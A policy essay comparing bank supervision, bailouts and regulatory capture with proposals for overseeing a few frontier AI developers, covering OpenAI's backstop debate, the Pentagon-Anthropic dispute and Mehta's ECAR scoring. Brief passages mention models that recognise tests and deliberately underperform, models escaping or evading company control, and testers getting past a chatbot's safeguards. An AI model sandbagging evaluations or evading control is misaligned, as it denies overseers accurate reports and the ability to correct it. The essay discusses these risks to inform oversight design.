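In March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank, only the sixteenth-largest American bank, lost $42 billion of deposits in a day, after mistakes by its managers and its supervisors. More than 90 percent of its deposits were above the insurance limit. Officials guaranteed all deposits there and at Signature Bank because they feared runs on many other mid-sized banks. They did not protect shareholders or bondholders. A week later, Switzerland faced the collapse of Credit Suisse. It had a resolution plan for the bank but instead arranged a sale to UBS, with a state guarantee against some of the losses.

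Planning for bank failures had some effect, since investors did lose money in both countries. But officials still gave more protection than the rules had promised, and today's lenders to large banks have seen them do it.

### OpenAI's backstop

When people call an AI developer too big to fail, they may mean that a government would save it from bankruptcy, or that a government would be unwilling to stop it, however dangerous its work had become. Either can be true without the other. A government might let a developer's investors lose everything and hand its models to a rival, or it might rescue a struggling developer but forbid it to train anything new.

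Most public argument has been about bankruptcy. On November 5, 2025, Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, suggested the government could guarantee loans for AI infrastructure. ITPro's *‘Governments should not pick winners or losers’* quotes her as saying this would make borrowing cheaper and let companies borrow more for each dollar of their own money. Her reasoning matches the bank example almost exactly.

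Friar soon retracted the idea, writing that OpenAI was "not seeking a government backstop" (SpaceDaily, *After criticism, OpenAI retracts government guarantee idea*, 2025). Altman wrote, "If we screw up and can’t fix it, we should fail" (PC Gamer, *OpenAI's Sam Altman is not looking for government rescue*). Officials said the administration had no plans for a backstop (Bloomberg Government, *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar*, 2025).

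Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, was not reassured and wrote to Altman in January (Warren, 2026). She noted that nine days before Friar spoke, OpenAI had urged the White House to use grants, loans or loan guarantees to expand American manufacturing, including production of power grid equipment. Altman had ruled out guarantees for OpenAI's own data centers but not guarantees for the whole industry, which would benefit OpenAI.

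Altman had also discussed rescues a few weeks earlier, in Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025). Asked about insurance, he said he expected the government to end up as "the insurer of last resort" because AI would matter so much to the economy, though he did not want it to write OpenAI's policies. This was a fairly ordinary prediction, but lenders who believe it have less reason to charge for risk.

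OpenAI is also tied financially to other firms, somewhat as Continental was through its deposits. Warren counted about $1.4 trillion in OpenAI commitments over eight years, when the company's annualized revenue was about $20 billion. OpenAI had promised to buy $250 billion of computing from Microsoft, which owned roughly 27 percent of it, and $300 billion from Oracle. Companies such as Oracle and CoreWeave had borrowed almost $100 billion to build data centers for OpenAI. If OpenAI failed, these companies and their lenders would bear some of the losses.

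### Would a government pay?

David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, argued against a rescue. ITPro quotes him as saying that the United States had at least five major frontier developers, and that if one failed, others would take its place. Each merger between developers weakens this argument, and if only two were left, letting one fail would give the other a monopoly.

In *How To Grow Too Big To Fail*, the policy writer Anton Leicht gives other reasons to doubt that the US government would rescue OpenAI. He compares the company with the carmakers rescued in 2008 and 2009, which employed many people in a politically important state, and with the aircraft maker Lockheed, rescued in 1971 because the military needed it. OpenAI has few employees, mostly in California. Other companies could also reuse its chips and data centers, whereas a failed carmaker's factories lose much of their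 value. A bailout would also be unpopular because AI is.

Leicht thinks OpenAI gains from seeming too big to fail even if no bailout ever comes, because the impression reassures investors and makes officials hesitate to withdraw other support. That fits the bank example, in which a 30 percent chance of rescue was enough to change the owners' choice. Albergotti (2025), in *Why OpenAI won’t need a government bailout*, saw no parallel with banks because failure is normal in Silicon Valley. But few start-ups that fail there have partners carrying billions in debt on their behalf.

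The politics have also changed since 2025. In June 2026, President Trump hinted that he liked the idea of the government owning shares in AI companies (Ma 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*). Two months later, Schneier (2026) proposed nationalizing OpenAI and Anthropic if the markets reject them, in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*. A government that owned part of a developer would lose money if the developer failed or if regulators slowed it down.

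An expected bailout would probably add very little directly to the risk of human extinction, since a promise to repay lenders would then be as worthless as insurance. Cheaper loans could still speed up the race by paying for more chips, though in Gan's model that matters only for labs already racing at full capacity. The promise matters more for disasters that a developer could not pay for but a government could, such as an AI-assisted cyberattack that caused a trillion dollars of damage. If lenders expected the state to keep the company running after such a disaster, they would have less reason to ask about its safeguards.

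### What a bust would leave behind

Refusing to rescue anyone has a drawback too, because bigger firms usually buy the failed ones, which makes the industry more concentrated. JPMorgan Chase took over Bear Stearns and Washington Mutual in 2008 and First Republic in 2023. After the Panic of 1893, about a quarter of American railroad mileage went into receivership, and by 1906 seven groups controlled about two-thirds of the network.

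Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the US Federal Communications Commission, warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (2026) that a railroad-style bust in AI could let the dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. If Google took over OpenAI, the concentration of computing power among the five American developers, measured by HHI, would rise from about 2,220 to nearly 3,700.

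Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* likewise expects that consolidation could leave the gains from AI with the owners of the data centers. It suggests that open-weight models would partly remedy this, because they would survive the bust and others could build on them. That would limit the surviving firms' market power but would not make AI harder to misuse.

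A bust could therefore produce the dependence that makes the next rescue likely. In *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, Sherer of the Open Markets Institute urges officials to prepare now to refuse bailouts. Antitrust officials would also have to prepare, since they would face pressure to approve any sale that avoided a bailout.

### Stopping a developer the government relies on

A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon shows how hard it is to give up an AI model. Anthropic refused to let the military use its products for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. In March 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk and gave the Pentagon and its contractors six months to stop using Anthropic's products. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reports that until shortly before then, Anthropic had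 provided the only AI system that could run in the Pentagon's classified cloud.

Officials could swap one model for another in minutes, but Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* predicted that retraining the people who relied on Claude would take much longer. In Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026), the head of one contractor estimated that certifying a replacement could take 12 to 18 months. Palantir would have to rebuild parts of Maven, its software for intelligence and targeting. Some staff went back to Excel, and others stalled, hoping the Pentagon and Anthropic would settle.

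By September, the Pentagon was still on course to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). It stopped using Claude more than a month after the deadline (Qué!, *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic*, 2026), about seven months after the order. So dependence delayed the government but didn't stop it. The Pentagon could turn to OpenAI, Google or xAI, whereas if Anthropic had been the only supplier, it would have had to choose between Claude and nothing.

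Courts have disagreed on whether the Pentagon acted legally. In September, an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk by two votes to one, according to Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic said the dispute had cost it billions of dollars in business. In a separate case, a judge had found that the Pentagon acted illegally (Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026)).

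In this case, though, Anthropic lost a customer but kept training new models. The government was also punishing the company for having too many restrictions. The judges in the majority took seriously the worry that an overly constrained model might shut down during a military operation. A military that depends on a model may well press for fewer safeguards on it.

Ordering a developer to stop training its next model should be easier in one way, because customers such as hospitals and armies could keep using the current one. The immediate losses would fall on investors. Most of Anthropic's value rests on expected growth, so a long halt could destroy much of it. Officials would worry about falling behind China, and Leicht notes that a stock market crash is also very damaging politically for any government. A developer's share price may therefore protect it from a halt better than its military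 contracts do.

A government can halt one of ten frontier developers with little disruption, but the other nine will carry on. Halting one of two would slow frontier development much more, but would leave the government dependent on the other.

### A living will for an AI developer?

Resolution planning could help if an AI developer went bankrupt. An ordinary bankruptcy court tries to raise money for creditors, and a developer's most valuable assets may be its model weights. A plan could settle in advance who may buy the weights, who guards them until the sale, and who keeps services running for customers that cannot switch quickly. If officials could step in early, they might also prevent the developer from taking desperate gambles, as failing banks tend to do.

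The same planning could make a developer easier to halt. If the Pentagon had certified a second model for classified work before the dispute, it would have had much less to replace in a hurry. Regulators could ask hospitals, banks and power companies to show that they can change suppliers within a set time.

But resolution is meant to keep a bank's essential services running while its owners change. If an AI model is itself the danger, officials would need to shut its services down. They would also have to know when to act. American law generally requires regulators to close a bank within 90 days once its owners' money falls to 2 percent of its assets. The nearest equivalent for AI is the capability thresholds in safety frameworks, which each developer writes for itself.

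## Are a few large banks easier to supervise than many small ones?

Officials can step in early at a failing firm only if they know what is going on inside it. Bank supervisors are responsible for both. They visit banks, read internal documents and press managers to change course, often over practices that no rule forbids. In *Evolving Bank Supervision*, Hsu (2024), then the acting head of the agency that supervises national banks, likens regulation to speed limits and supervision to safe driving.

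Supporters of a concentrated banking system, like supporters of having few AI developers, argue that a few firms are easier to watch. An agency with 300 supervisors can put 100 in each of three banks, or one in each of 300 banks. A team of 100 can include experts on trading, fraud and computer security, a range of expertise that a lone supervisor can't match. Skeptics reply that each of the three banks does many more kinds of business than a small lender, has lobbyists and expensive lawyers, and can offer supervisors well-paid jobs.

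### How many hours does a bank take?

Federal Reserve supervisors record the hours they spend on each bank. *Resource Allocation in Bank Supervision* (Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend, 2021) uses these records for about 770 bank holding companies from 1998 to 2014 to estimate how much supervision reduces risk and how the work grows with a bank's size.

Supervisors spend more time on troubled banks, so simply comparing banks could make supervision look useless or even harmful. Eisenbach and colleagues looked for differences in supervisory hours that were unrelated to the bank's condition. For example, a bank gets less attention when other banks in its Federal Reserve district need more. A small, healthy bank also gets less in the year after an examination, because the Fed has to examine it only every second year.

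Doubling the hours spent supervising a bank cut its chance of severe stress in the following year by 2.3 percentage points, from an average of 5.3 percent. Severe stress meant failing or getting one of the two worst supervisory ratings. For the riskiest banks, the reduction was about 8 points.

The work also grew more slowly than the banks did. To keep a bank's risk at a given level, supervisors needed

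hours = c × assets^0.6

where c depends on how risky the bank is and how safe supervisors want it to be. Doubling a bank's size multiplies the hours by 2^0.6, or about 1.5. If a $10 billion bank takes 1,000 hours, ten of them take 10,000, while a single $100 billion bank takes about 4,000. Eisenbach and colleagues conclude that breaking up large banks would significantly increase risk unless supervisors got a lot more staff. The exponent ranged from 0.52 to 0.76 depending on how they measured distress, and at 0.76 they could not rule out that there was no saving at all.

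The Federal Reserve's supervisory hours still rose roughly in line with bank size, because supervisors cared much more about distress at large banks. In the example, the $100 billion bank would get close to 10,000 hours, which would make it safer than the ten small ones but would not free any supervisors for other work.

After the 2008 crisis, the Fed's supervisory staff grew by about half, yet the hours it spent on banks with less than $10 billion of assets fell by more than 20 percent, adjusted for size and risk. Large banks became safer, but risk at small banks rose by more than it fell at large ones, so the average bank was more likely to get into trouble. Summarizing related work, Eisenbach (2016) reported that when distress strains supervisors, they spend less time on small banks but no less on large ones. Small firms in an industry with a few giants may therefore get the worst supervision.

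About four-fifths of the observations came from banks with less than $10 billion in assets, so the estimate is less reliable for banks with trillions.

### What closer attention does

The Federal Reserve has twelve districts, and the supervisors in each concentrate on its largest banks. A bank that ranks fourth in one district might rank twentieth in New York's. According to Liberty Street Economics (2016), the five largest banks in a district get 15 to 50 percent more supervisory hours than banks of similar size elsewhere.

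*The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2016) estimates the effect of the extra attention that supervisors give to the largest banks in their district. It compares these banks with banks in other districts that had a similar size, structure and mix of loans but a lower local rank. The top-ranked banks had steadier earnings, and bad loans made up a 15 to 25 percent smaller share of their lending. Twenty percent more supervisory hours were associated with 9 to 10 percent less volatile earnings, a reduction in risk similar to that from an extra 1.5 to 2 percentage points of capital. The closely watched banks were just as profitable and did not grow significantly more slowly.

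Hirtle and colleagues could not fully rule out another explanation based on the charter value theory, that a bank among the largest in its district faces less competition and has a more valuable franchise to protect. Their results held when they matched banks on measures of franchise value, but those measures are rough.

An office move provided a stronger test. In 1983 the regional body that supervised savings and loan associations (thrifts) in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas moved from Little Rock to Dallas. Kandrac and Schlusche (2018), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking*, report that 37 of the 48 people in its supervision division quit instead of moving, leaving two field agents to cover almost 500 thrifts across 550,000 square miles. Examinations per thrift fell by 28 percent, and many of the remaining ones lasted less than a day.

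The move had nothing to do with the state of the thrifts, and the rules did not change, so Kandrac and Schlusche could compare federally chartered thrifts in the five states with those elsewhere. Before the move, the two groups' holdings of risky property loans had followed parallel trends. By the end of 1985, these loans' share of assets had risen about 7 percentage points more at the poorly supervised thrifts than at the others. The average thrift's own money was only about 3.5 percent of its assets, so losing half the value of the extra loans would have wiped that money out.

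These thrifts also grew 15 to 21 percent faster. They reported slightly better capital ratios than other thrifts, but once Kandrac and Schlusche excluded accounting devices, the thrifts' ratios were about 1 percentage point worse. The extra risks raised the odds of failure by an estimated 30 percent, which implies about 24 additional failures and $5.4 billion in costs to the insurance fund. Supervisors were also slower to close insolvent thrifts, which made each failure more expensive.

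The oil and property boom in Texas at the time does not seem to explain why thrifts took more risk. Kandrac and Schlusche found the same change in Arkansas, which produced little oil, when they compared it with neighbouring Missouri. Commercial banks in the five states, which had different supervisors from the thrifts, showed no such change. The thrifts stopped adding risk in early 1986, when 250 supervisors and examiners arrived from other districts for six weeks of intensive supervision.

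This episode supports the argument for having few firms, since two agents could have monitored five thrifts but not 500. Commercial banks escaped the damage because they had a different supervisor, which also shows the danger of relying on a single one.

Even a small loss of contact between banks and their supervisors seems to matter. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Does Local Supervision Affect Banks’ Risk Taking?* (2017) describes research showing that banks borrowed more after supervisors closed field offices, especially where the closure lengthened the drive between bank and supervisor. More distant supervisors find it harder to learn things that don't appear in financial statements.

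### Complexity and capture

In 1993 the United States had five banks with more than $100 billion in assets. By 2024 it had 32, with over $17 trillion in total, according to Hsu. Inflation and economic growth explain some of this, but the banks had also become more complex. Hsu says the 2008 crisis showed that a single on-site team could not supervise a global bank, however much staff and authority it had. Agencies now add teams that study one subject, such as cyber risk, across many banks.

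This is compatible with the economies of scale that Eisenbach and colleagues found. By their formula, a bank 100 times larger than another needs about 16 times the hours of supervision. That is far fewer hours per dollar of assets, but it is still too much work for one team, and someone has to combine the teams' findings.

Large banks may also have more influence over their regulators. Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees. It can result from money, jobs and political friends, or from supervisors spending years in a bank's offices and coming to see things its way. In 2009 the New York Fed asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, why its supervisors had missed so much before the financial crisis. Beim reported that they deferred too much to the banks and were afraid to speak up.

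A firm does not have to be a giant to put political pressure on its regulators. Charles Keating, who owned a thrift called Lincoln Savings, had donated to five US senators. In 1987 those senators met the regulators who were examining Lincoln. Officials in Washington later took the case away from the San Francisco office, which wanted to act. Lincoln failed in 1989, costing taxpayers about $3 billion.

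Having fewer firms could reduce or worsen regulatory capture. A fragmented system lets banks shop for a lenient supervisor. Hirtle and colleagues cite research by Marcelo Rezende showing that American banks that switch between state and national charters typically get a better rating from the new supervisor. If one agency oversaw three banks, they could not shop for a supervisor. But the agency's staff would have only three banks to move to if they wanted to use their expertise in the private sector, so they might hesitate to antagonize any of them.

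The evidence on banks hiring former regulators is mixed, according to *Lessons on supervisory effectiveness* (Badev, Baztán Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2025), a literature review for the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards. Some research finds that banks take less risk after hiring former regulators, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they hire them to get lenient supervision.

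### Seeing a problem and acting on it

Silicon Valley Bank failed even though its supervisors knew it had problems. The Federal Reserve's own review, in April 2023, found that the bank had 31 open supervisory warnings when it failed, about three times as many as its peers. Supervisors had noticed weaknesses in how it managed the risk of rising interest rates, a major cause of its failure, and were planning to lower its rating when it collapsed. The bank had tripled in size between 2019 and 2021, and its growth had moved it from the Fed's regional-bank supervisors to its large-bank supervisors, so a new team was still getting to know the bank as the danger grew.

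The other two large failures that spring, First Republic and Signature, were mid-sized banks like Silicon Valley Bank, ranked 14th and 29th in the country. An industry of three banks would have no such middle tier for supervisors to neglect. But Credit Suisse collapsed even though Switzerland had only two global banks and one regulator, FINMA. FINMA reported afterwards that it had carried out 108 on-site reviews at Credit Suisse between 2018 and 2022 and listed 382 points that needed action. It asked for stronger powers, including the power to fine banks.

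Tarullo (2026), a former Federal Reserve governor, doubts in *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* that better leadership would be enough. He notes that the shortcomings at the three American banks lasted several years, under both Democratic and Republican appointees. Congress has never said how safe supervisors should make banks, so it is hard to say what the supervisors should have done. Senior officials also struggle to judge whether a supervisor is doing a good job, because a bank's risks are hard to see. They respond by standardizing the work, which discourages the judgment that makes supervision valuable.

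Hsu describes the same habit from the inside. After a public failure, supervisors fear criticism and fall back on checklists that give every item equal weight. Tarullo also cites reports that the Federal Reserve planned to cut its supervisory staff by 30 percent. Such cuts would be dangerous with any number of banks, though small banks would probably lose the most attention, based on Eisenbach and colleagues' estimates.

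### Why was Canada calmer?

About 9,000 American banks failed in the early 1930s. No Canadian banks failed then or in 2008. Canada has long had a handful of large national banks, while the United States had thousands of small ones and several competing regulators.

Bordo, Redish and Rockoff (2015), in *Why didn't Canada have a banking crisis in 2008*, trace the difference between Canada and the United States to institutions from the early nineteenth century. Canada let banks open branches across the country, and they grew into a few large firms that eventually took over most mortgage lending and investment banking. By 2008 one federal regulator could see nearly all of this business. American states kept banks small and local, so much of American finance developed outside them, in investment banks and money-market funds that no single regulator could see as a whole.

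A single regulator can't explain all of Canada's record, though, because Canada created its present one only in 1987, after two banks failed in 1985. During the Depression it had a small inspector's office, set up after another bank failed in 1923. Nationwide branching probably mattered more in those years, because a Canadian bank could cover losses on prairie farms with profits from Toronto, while a bank in rural Kansas could not.

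Other differences mattered in 2008. Canadian home buyers with small deposits had to take out mortgage insurance, most of it government-backed. Regulators capped most banks' assets at about 20 times their capital. The government also bought about C$69 billion of insured mortgages to keep banks supplied with cash.

Iceland shows that having few banks and one supervisor is not enough to prevent a banking collapse. Three banks held most of the country's banking assets, and all three collapsed within a week in October 2008. Canada's own government saw a limit to the benefits of concentration in 1998, when it blocked two mergers among the country's largest banks, partly because it thought it would have fewer options if a merged bank later got into trouble.

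### What makes supervision work?

Badev and colleagues write that bank supervisors need a clear mandate to keep banks safe, independence, enough legal powers and enough skilled staff. Their list does not include a small number of banks. On-site inspections help, and banks record likely losses more cautiously after them. Supervisors do best when they intervene well before a bank breaches a formal limit. They also need a credible way to close a failing bank, because otherwise they may let it carry on for fear of the damage its failure would do.

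Concentration makes it easier to give every bank a skilled team of supervisors. But it also makes it harder to close a failing bank, because each failure does more damage and leaves fewer healthy banks to take over the customers.

Concentration also makes it harder for supervisors to learn from comparing banks. Badev and colleagues recommend such comparisons to find outliers, and Hirtle and colleagues suggest that supervisors may spread good practice from one bank to the next. If one bank out of thirty sets aside half as much as the others for bad loans, a supervisor knows which one to question first, but if there are only two banks and they differ by that much, it isn't obvious which is wrong.

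## Could governments oversee a handful of AI developers?

No American or British agency supervises AI developers the way the Federal Reserve supervises banks. Officials test some new models with the companies' permission, and a few U.S. states require developers to publish or report certain information. Several proposals would go much further, and most of them depend on there being few developers.

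### What a supervisor would do

In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills proposes that the law bar companies from certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless they accept supervision. Supervisors could then read internal documents, observe meetings and interview staff at every level. If they found a problem, they could give informal advice, require changes, delay a release or, in extreme cases, revoke the company's licence.

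Supervisors would decide when to step in. Wills thinks this suits AI because the technology changes quickly and nobody yet knows which rules to write. A government could start by learning how the companies work and sharing good safety practices among them, then become stricter if it found serious danger. But companies may not know what will satisfy their supervisors, and supervisors could use their discretion unfairly.

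Other advocates want to supervise AI developers the way American officials supervise the largest banks, an approach known as dedicated continuous supervision. Each company gets its own team, which learns the company's systems, habits and key people. The team receives daily to quarterly reports, holds regular meetings, and picks topics to study in depth.

Government supervisors might receive logs of what a developer's AI models do inside the company, along with the reasoning the models write out as they work. They would first check how the company manages risk, then investigate further if something looked odd, for example by rerunning a safety test with a surprisingly good result. They would also need a version of each model without safeguards, to see what it could do for someone who got around those safeguards. They would rarely need the training algorithms, which are among a company's most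 valuable secrets.

The argument for continuous oversight is that a model can be dangerous before its release. Companies concentrate their safety tests around releases, but they often use a new model internally first, including to help build the next one. During that time someone could steal it, or it could escape the company's control. An inspection just before release would come too late to prevent either.

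### How many supervisors would it take?

In 2014 the Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 staff exclusively to each of the eight largest bank holding companies. At that rate, five AI developers would need 75 to 100 supervisors, and fifty would need 750 to 1,000.

If each supervisor costs $500,000 a year, including equipment and a salary that might attract some engineers from industry, supervising five developers would cost $38 million to $50 million a year. Bank supervisors usually charge the banks for their work. If AI developers paid this way, the total for all five would be less than 0.1% of Anthropic's current annual revenue. Supervising fifty developers would cost $375 million to $500 million a year, and most of them would be too small to pay an equal share easily.

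Having five developers rather than fifty makes a real difference to oversight, but these numbers give little support to mergers among today's leaders. Combining two of five developers would free at most 20 supervisors, and probably fewer, since the merged company would need a larger team.

A government can also closely supervise only some companies without limiting how many exist. The Federal Reserve gave its fullest attention to eight companies out of thousands. This works if the firms below the cutoff are much less dangerous, which is a safer assumption for small banks than for AI companies a few months behind the leaders.

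### Who does the job today?

The nearest American equivalent is a unit of the Commerce Department that began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Companies volunteer their models for it to test, and none of its six teams was hiring at the end of September, according to *Careers at CAISSI* from NIST, its parent agency.

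Congress gave the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) up to $10 million for fiscal 2026. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts its funding for the year at about $15 million, counting half of a two-year government loan. Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. Transformer reports that the British institute has more than three times as many staff as CAISI, so CAISI probably has a few dozen people. At the Federal Reserve's staffing rate, they could supervise about two developers if they all gave up their other work.

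The British institute has roughly enough technical staff for five developers, though many of those staff do research. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for the institute in October. Its testers are good at finding weaknesses. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that they got OpenAI's newest chatbot to give hacking tips after about six hours. Transformer notes that OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents on their mid-2026 models list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none that the American one found.

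Neither body can order a company to do anything. In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, could only urge developers not to release a system if they cannot control its risks. His government is considering how companies should report serious AI incidents and near misses.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them and report serious incidents. Officials at the EU's AI Office can demand documents, evaluate a model, order a company to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue. These powers took effect on August 2, 2026, according to the website veda.ng. The European Commission said in 2025 that the office had more than 125 staff, but they also run research programmes and deal with the rest of the Act. Frontier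 developers do most of their work in the United States and China, which makes it harder for the office to have the close, daily contact that bank supervisors have with banks.

### A government that can stop a release

The American government has stopped releases even without a dedicated supervisor for AI developers. In 2026 it imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which took them offline, and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. The center seems to have tested an Anthropic model days before the export controls, but Transformer reports that its findings had little influence. The president's advisers and several business leaders fought over the decision.

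A bank supervisor who closes a bank usually has years of reports on it and a legal standard to apply. The officials who blocked Anthropic's models had neither. Without such reports and a standard, a company can't tell whether better safeguards or better connections will get its model approved, so it has less reason to spend money on safeguards.

The center has also lost independence. In April the White House removed the center's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. His replacement left within months, and in June the administration stopped the center from publishing its assessments. In October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials would move there. By November, staff were informally reporting to a White House office, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Some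 people think this arrangement will bring the center more money and attention, while critics fear that officials will soften its findings to please the industry.

Congress may strengthen the center, but only modestly. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), a House committee unanimously approved a bill that would write the center into law and authorize $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that sum insufficient and proposed an amendment to make it $100 million, then withdrew it. A broader draft bill would have the center license private auditors. Frontier developers would have to hire one, but would not have to follow its recommendations.

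### What the states require

State laws fill part of the gap, mainly by making large developers disclose more.

| State | In effect from | Which developers | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | January 2026 | Those that train a model with more than 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, send the state regular summaries of the risks from models used internally, protect whistleblowers |
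| New York | January 2027 | Large frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue | Register with the state, publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois | January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |

The law firm Morrison Foerster describes Illinois's law as the first in any state to require such audits. The five American developers at or near the frontier almost certainly meet the thresholds, and few other model developers earn enough to do so.

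These laws would give a supervisor useful information, especially California's summaries about internal models. But they let the companies write their own safety frameworks, and none gives officials a general power to delay a release. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation, but Anthropic took in that much revenue about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026, so the fine would matter mostly for the bad publicity.

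The state laws may not last. Roll Call reports that the broader federal draft would override many state AI laws, though Transformer says this provision left the draft almost no chance of passing in the current Congress. The White House accord of September relies on voluntary commitments, and ABC News notes that the administration has not said how it will check that companies keep them.

### Why AI is harder to supervise than banking

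Bank supervisors can compare a bank's capital with a required minimum, but there is no agreed number for the safety of an AI model. British testers needed six hours to get past a chatbot's safeguards, and there is no standard for whether sixty hours would be enough. Some models can also recognize a test and deliberately underperform. Government supervisors who delayed a model's release would therefore have to rely on judgment, while the company's staff would know the model far better than they did.

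Supervisors also need to see models that the public cannot. The EU's rules impose some duties during development, but Mehta (2026) notes in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* that tools a company builds only for its own use remain largely outside any formal regime. A legal right to see internal models would fix this more reliably than voluntary testing, because a company can withdraw its permission. Spies could target supervisors who have this access, but testing the most sensitive models at the developer's offices would reduce that risk.

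Wills worries that companies can pay far more than governments, which makes it hard for governments to hire experts and easy for companies to poach them. He thinks some people will accept less money to serve the public and have real authority. The British institute's hiring supports him. Its chief technology officer used to lead a team at OpenAI, and the head of its testing team chose the institute over a job in San Francisco.

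Lawfare published a proposal to use self-regulatory organizations, industry bodies that write and enforce rules under federal supervision. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) does this for American stockbrokers. Members would fund such a body, so it could pay higher salaries. But FINRA has thousands of members, and a body with five members would depend on each for a large part of its budget.

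Regulatory capture is a greater danger when officials have wide discretion and work in private, as supervisors do. Bank regulators try to limit it by rotating staff among the firms they supervise every few years and making them wait before taking jobs at companies they oversaw. Governments can also come to depend on the companies they are supposed to oversee. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab, for example, will receive up to £200 million in AI model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic.

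Mehta warns of the opposite danger, that a government could use safety powers to spy on developers, demand secret access to their models or punish companies it dislikes. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon suggests this worry is not just theoretical. Mehta suggests limiting by law what officials may do with the data, letting companies appeal to judges and requiring the legislature to renew the powers periodically. Several developers would also be harder to intimidate than one, because officials would have to pressure all of them.

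Open-weight models are the largest gap in an oversight system built for a few American companies. The best ones now trail frontier models in cyber skills by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025, according to the AI Security Institute. If supervisors delayed a model for six months because it was too good at hacking, an open model with similar skills might be available by the end of the delay.

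Koonin argues more broadly, in a paper for the Hoover Institution, that no country acting alone can decide which capabilities exist, because the knowledge behind AI is public and the computing power is for sale. He thinks regulating how people use AI is more feasible than regulating its development. His argument is strongest for models some months behind the frontier. Few companies can afford to build the most advanced models, so supervisors could still see new dangers first and give hospitals, banks and software makers a few months to prepare.

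### Borrowing from Basel III

After the 2008 crisis, bank regulators added rules for dangers that build up across many banks at once. Basel III, the international agreement behind many of these rules, makes banks hold more capital when lending grows unusually fast relative to the economy. Mehta proposes something similar for AI that would cover the models developers use internally.

The first part is a reporting system. Company staff and outside researchers would tell a government coordinator about dangerous capabilities, security breaches and signs that a model was evading control. The coordinator would pass each report to a group of experts who already had a plan for that kind of threat. It would also look for patterns across companies. If the same trick for getting around safeguards worked at two of them, for example, the coordinator could warn the others.

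The second part scores each model. Mehta's main measure, effective compute-at-risk, is

ECAR = C × A × R

C is the computing power used in training, adjusted for efficiency. A is how independently the model can act, and R is how many people and systems it could affect. A and R run from 0 to 1, relative to the most independent and most widely used models so far. A model trained with 5 × 10^26 operations, with A at 0.8 and R at 0.5, scores 2 × 10^26. If the company kept it in a sealed test environment with R at 0.01, the score would be fifty times lower. Mehta would set a minimum R for very capable models, because a company can quickly connect a sealed model to the outside world.

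Another measure counts the hours that experts spend attacking a model, giving more weight to independent testers and to those with fuller access. If the company's own team has an independence weight of 0.3 and spends 1,000 hours with full access, that counts as 300 hours. Fully independent government testers who spend 1,000 hours using only the public interface, which has an access weight of 0.2, would add 200. With full access they would add 1,000, which would otherwise take five times as many testers. Mehta calls the access weights placeholders.

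A third score measures how consistently a model follows its safety rules under pressure. Models with a high ECAR, little testing or inconsistent behaviour would need more audits, tighter isolation or a slower release. The requirements would also become stricter for the leading developers when the whole industry sped up, which would reduce the reward for racing.

The main index of industry speed tracks changes in the leading developers' ECAR, in which A is measured relative to the most independent model so far. If every developer's models became twice as independent in a year, A would stay the same for all of them and the index would miss the change. It would have to show up in the dangerous-capability test results and the pace of benchmark improvement, which Mehta adds to the index. ECAR would also give a low score to a capable model that uses little computing power, such as DeepSeek's, unless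 the efficiency adjustment were large.

Banks have gamed similar measures by choosing favourable assumptions in their own risk models. In response, the Basel rules stop a bank's own calculation from reducing its risk total below 72.5 percent of the standard one. Mehta would likewise publish standard tables for scoring A and R and let outsiders audit the results. But AI capabilities have no equivalent of the accounts that auditors use to check a bank's loans. Mehta accepts that the scores could give false assurance and proposes testing them in a pilot, which would be voluntary because the American agencies that would run the system have no power to require reports.

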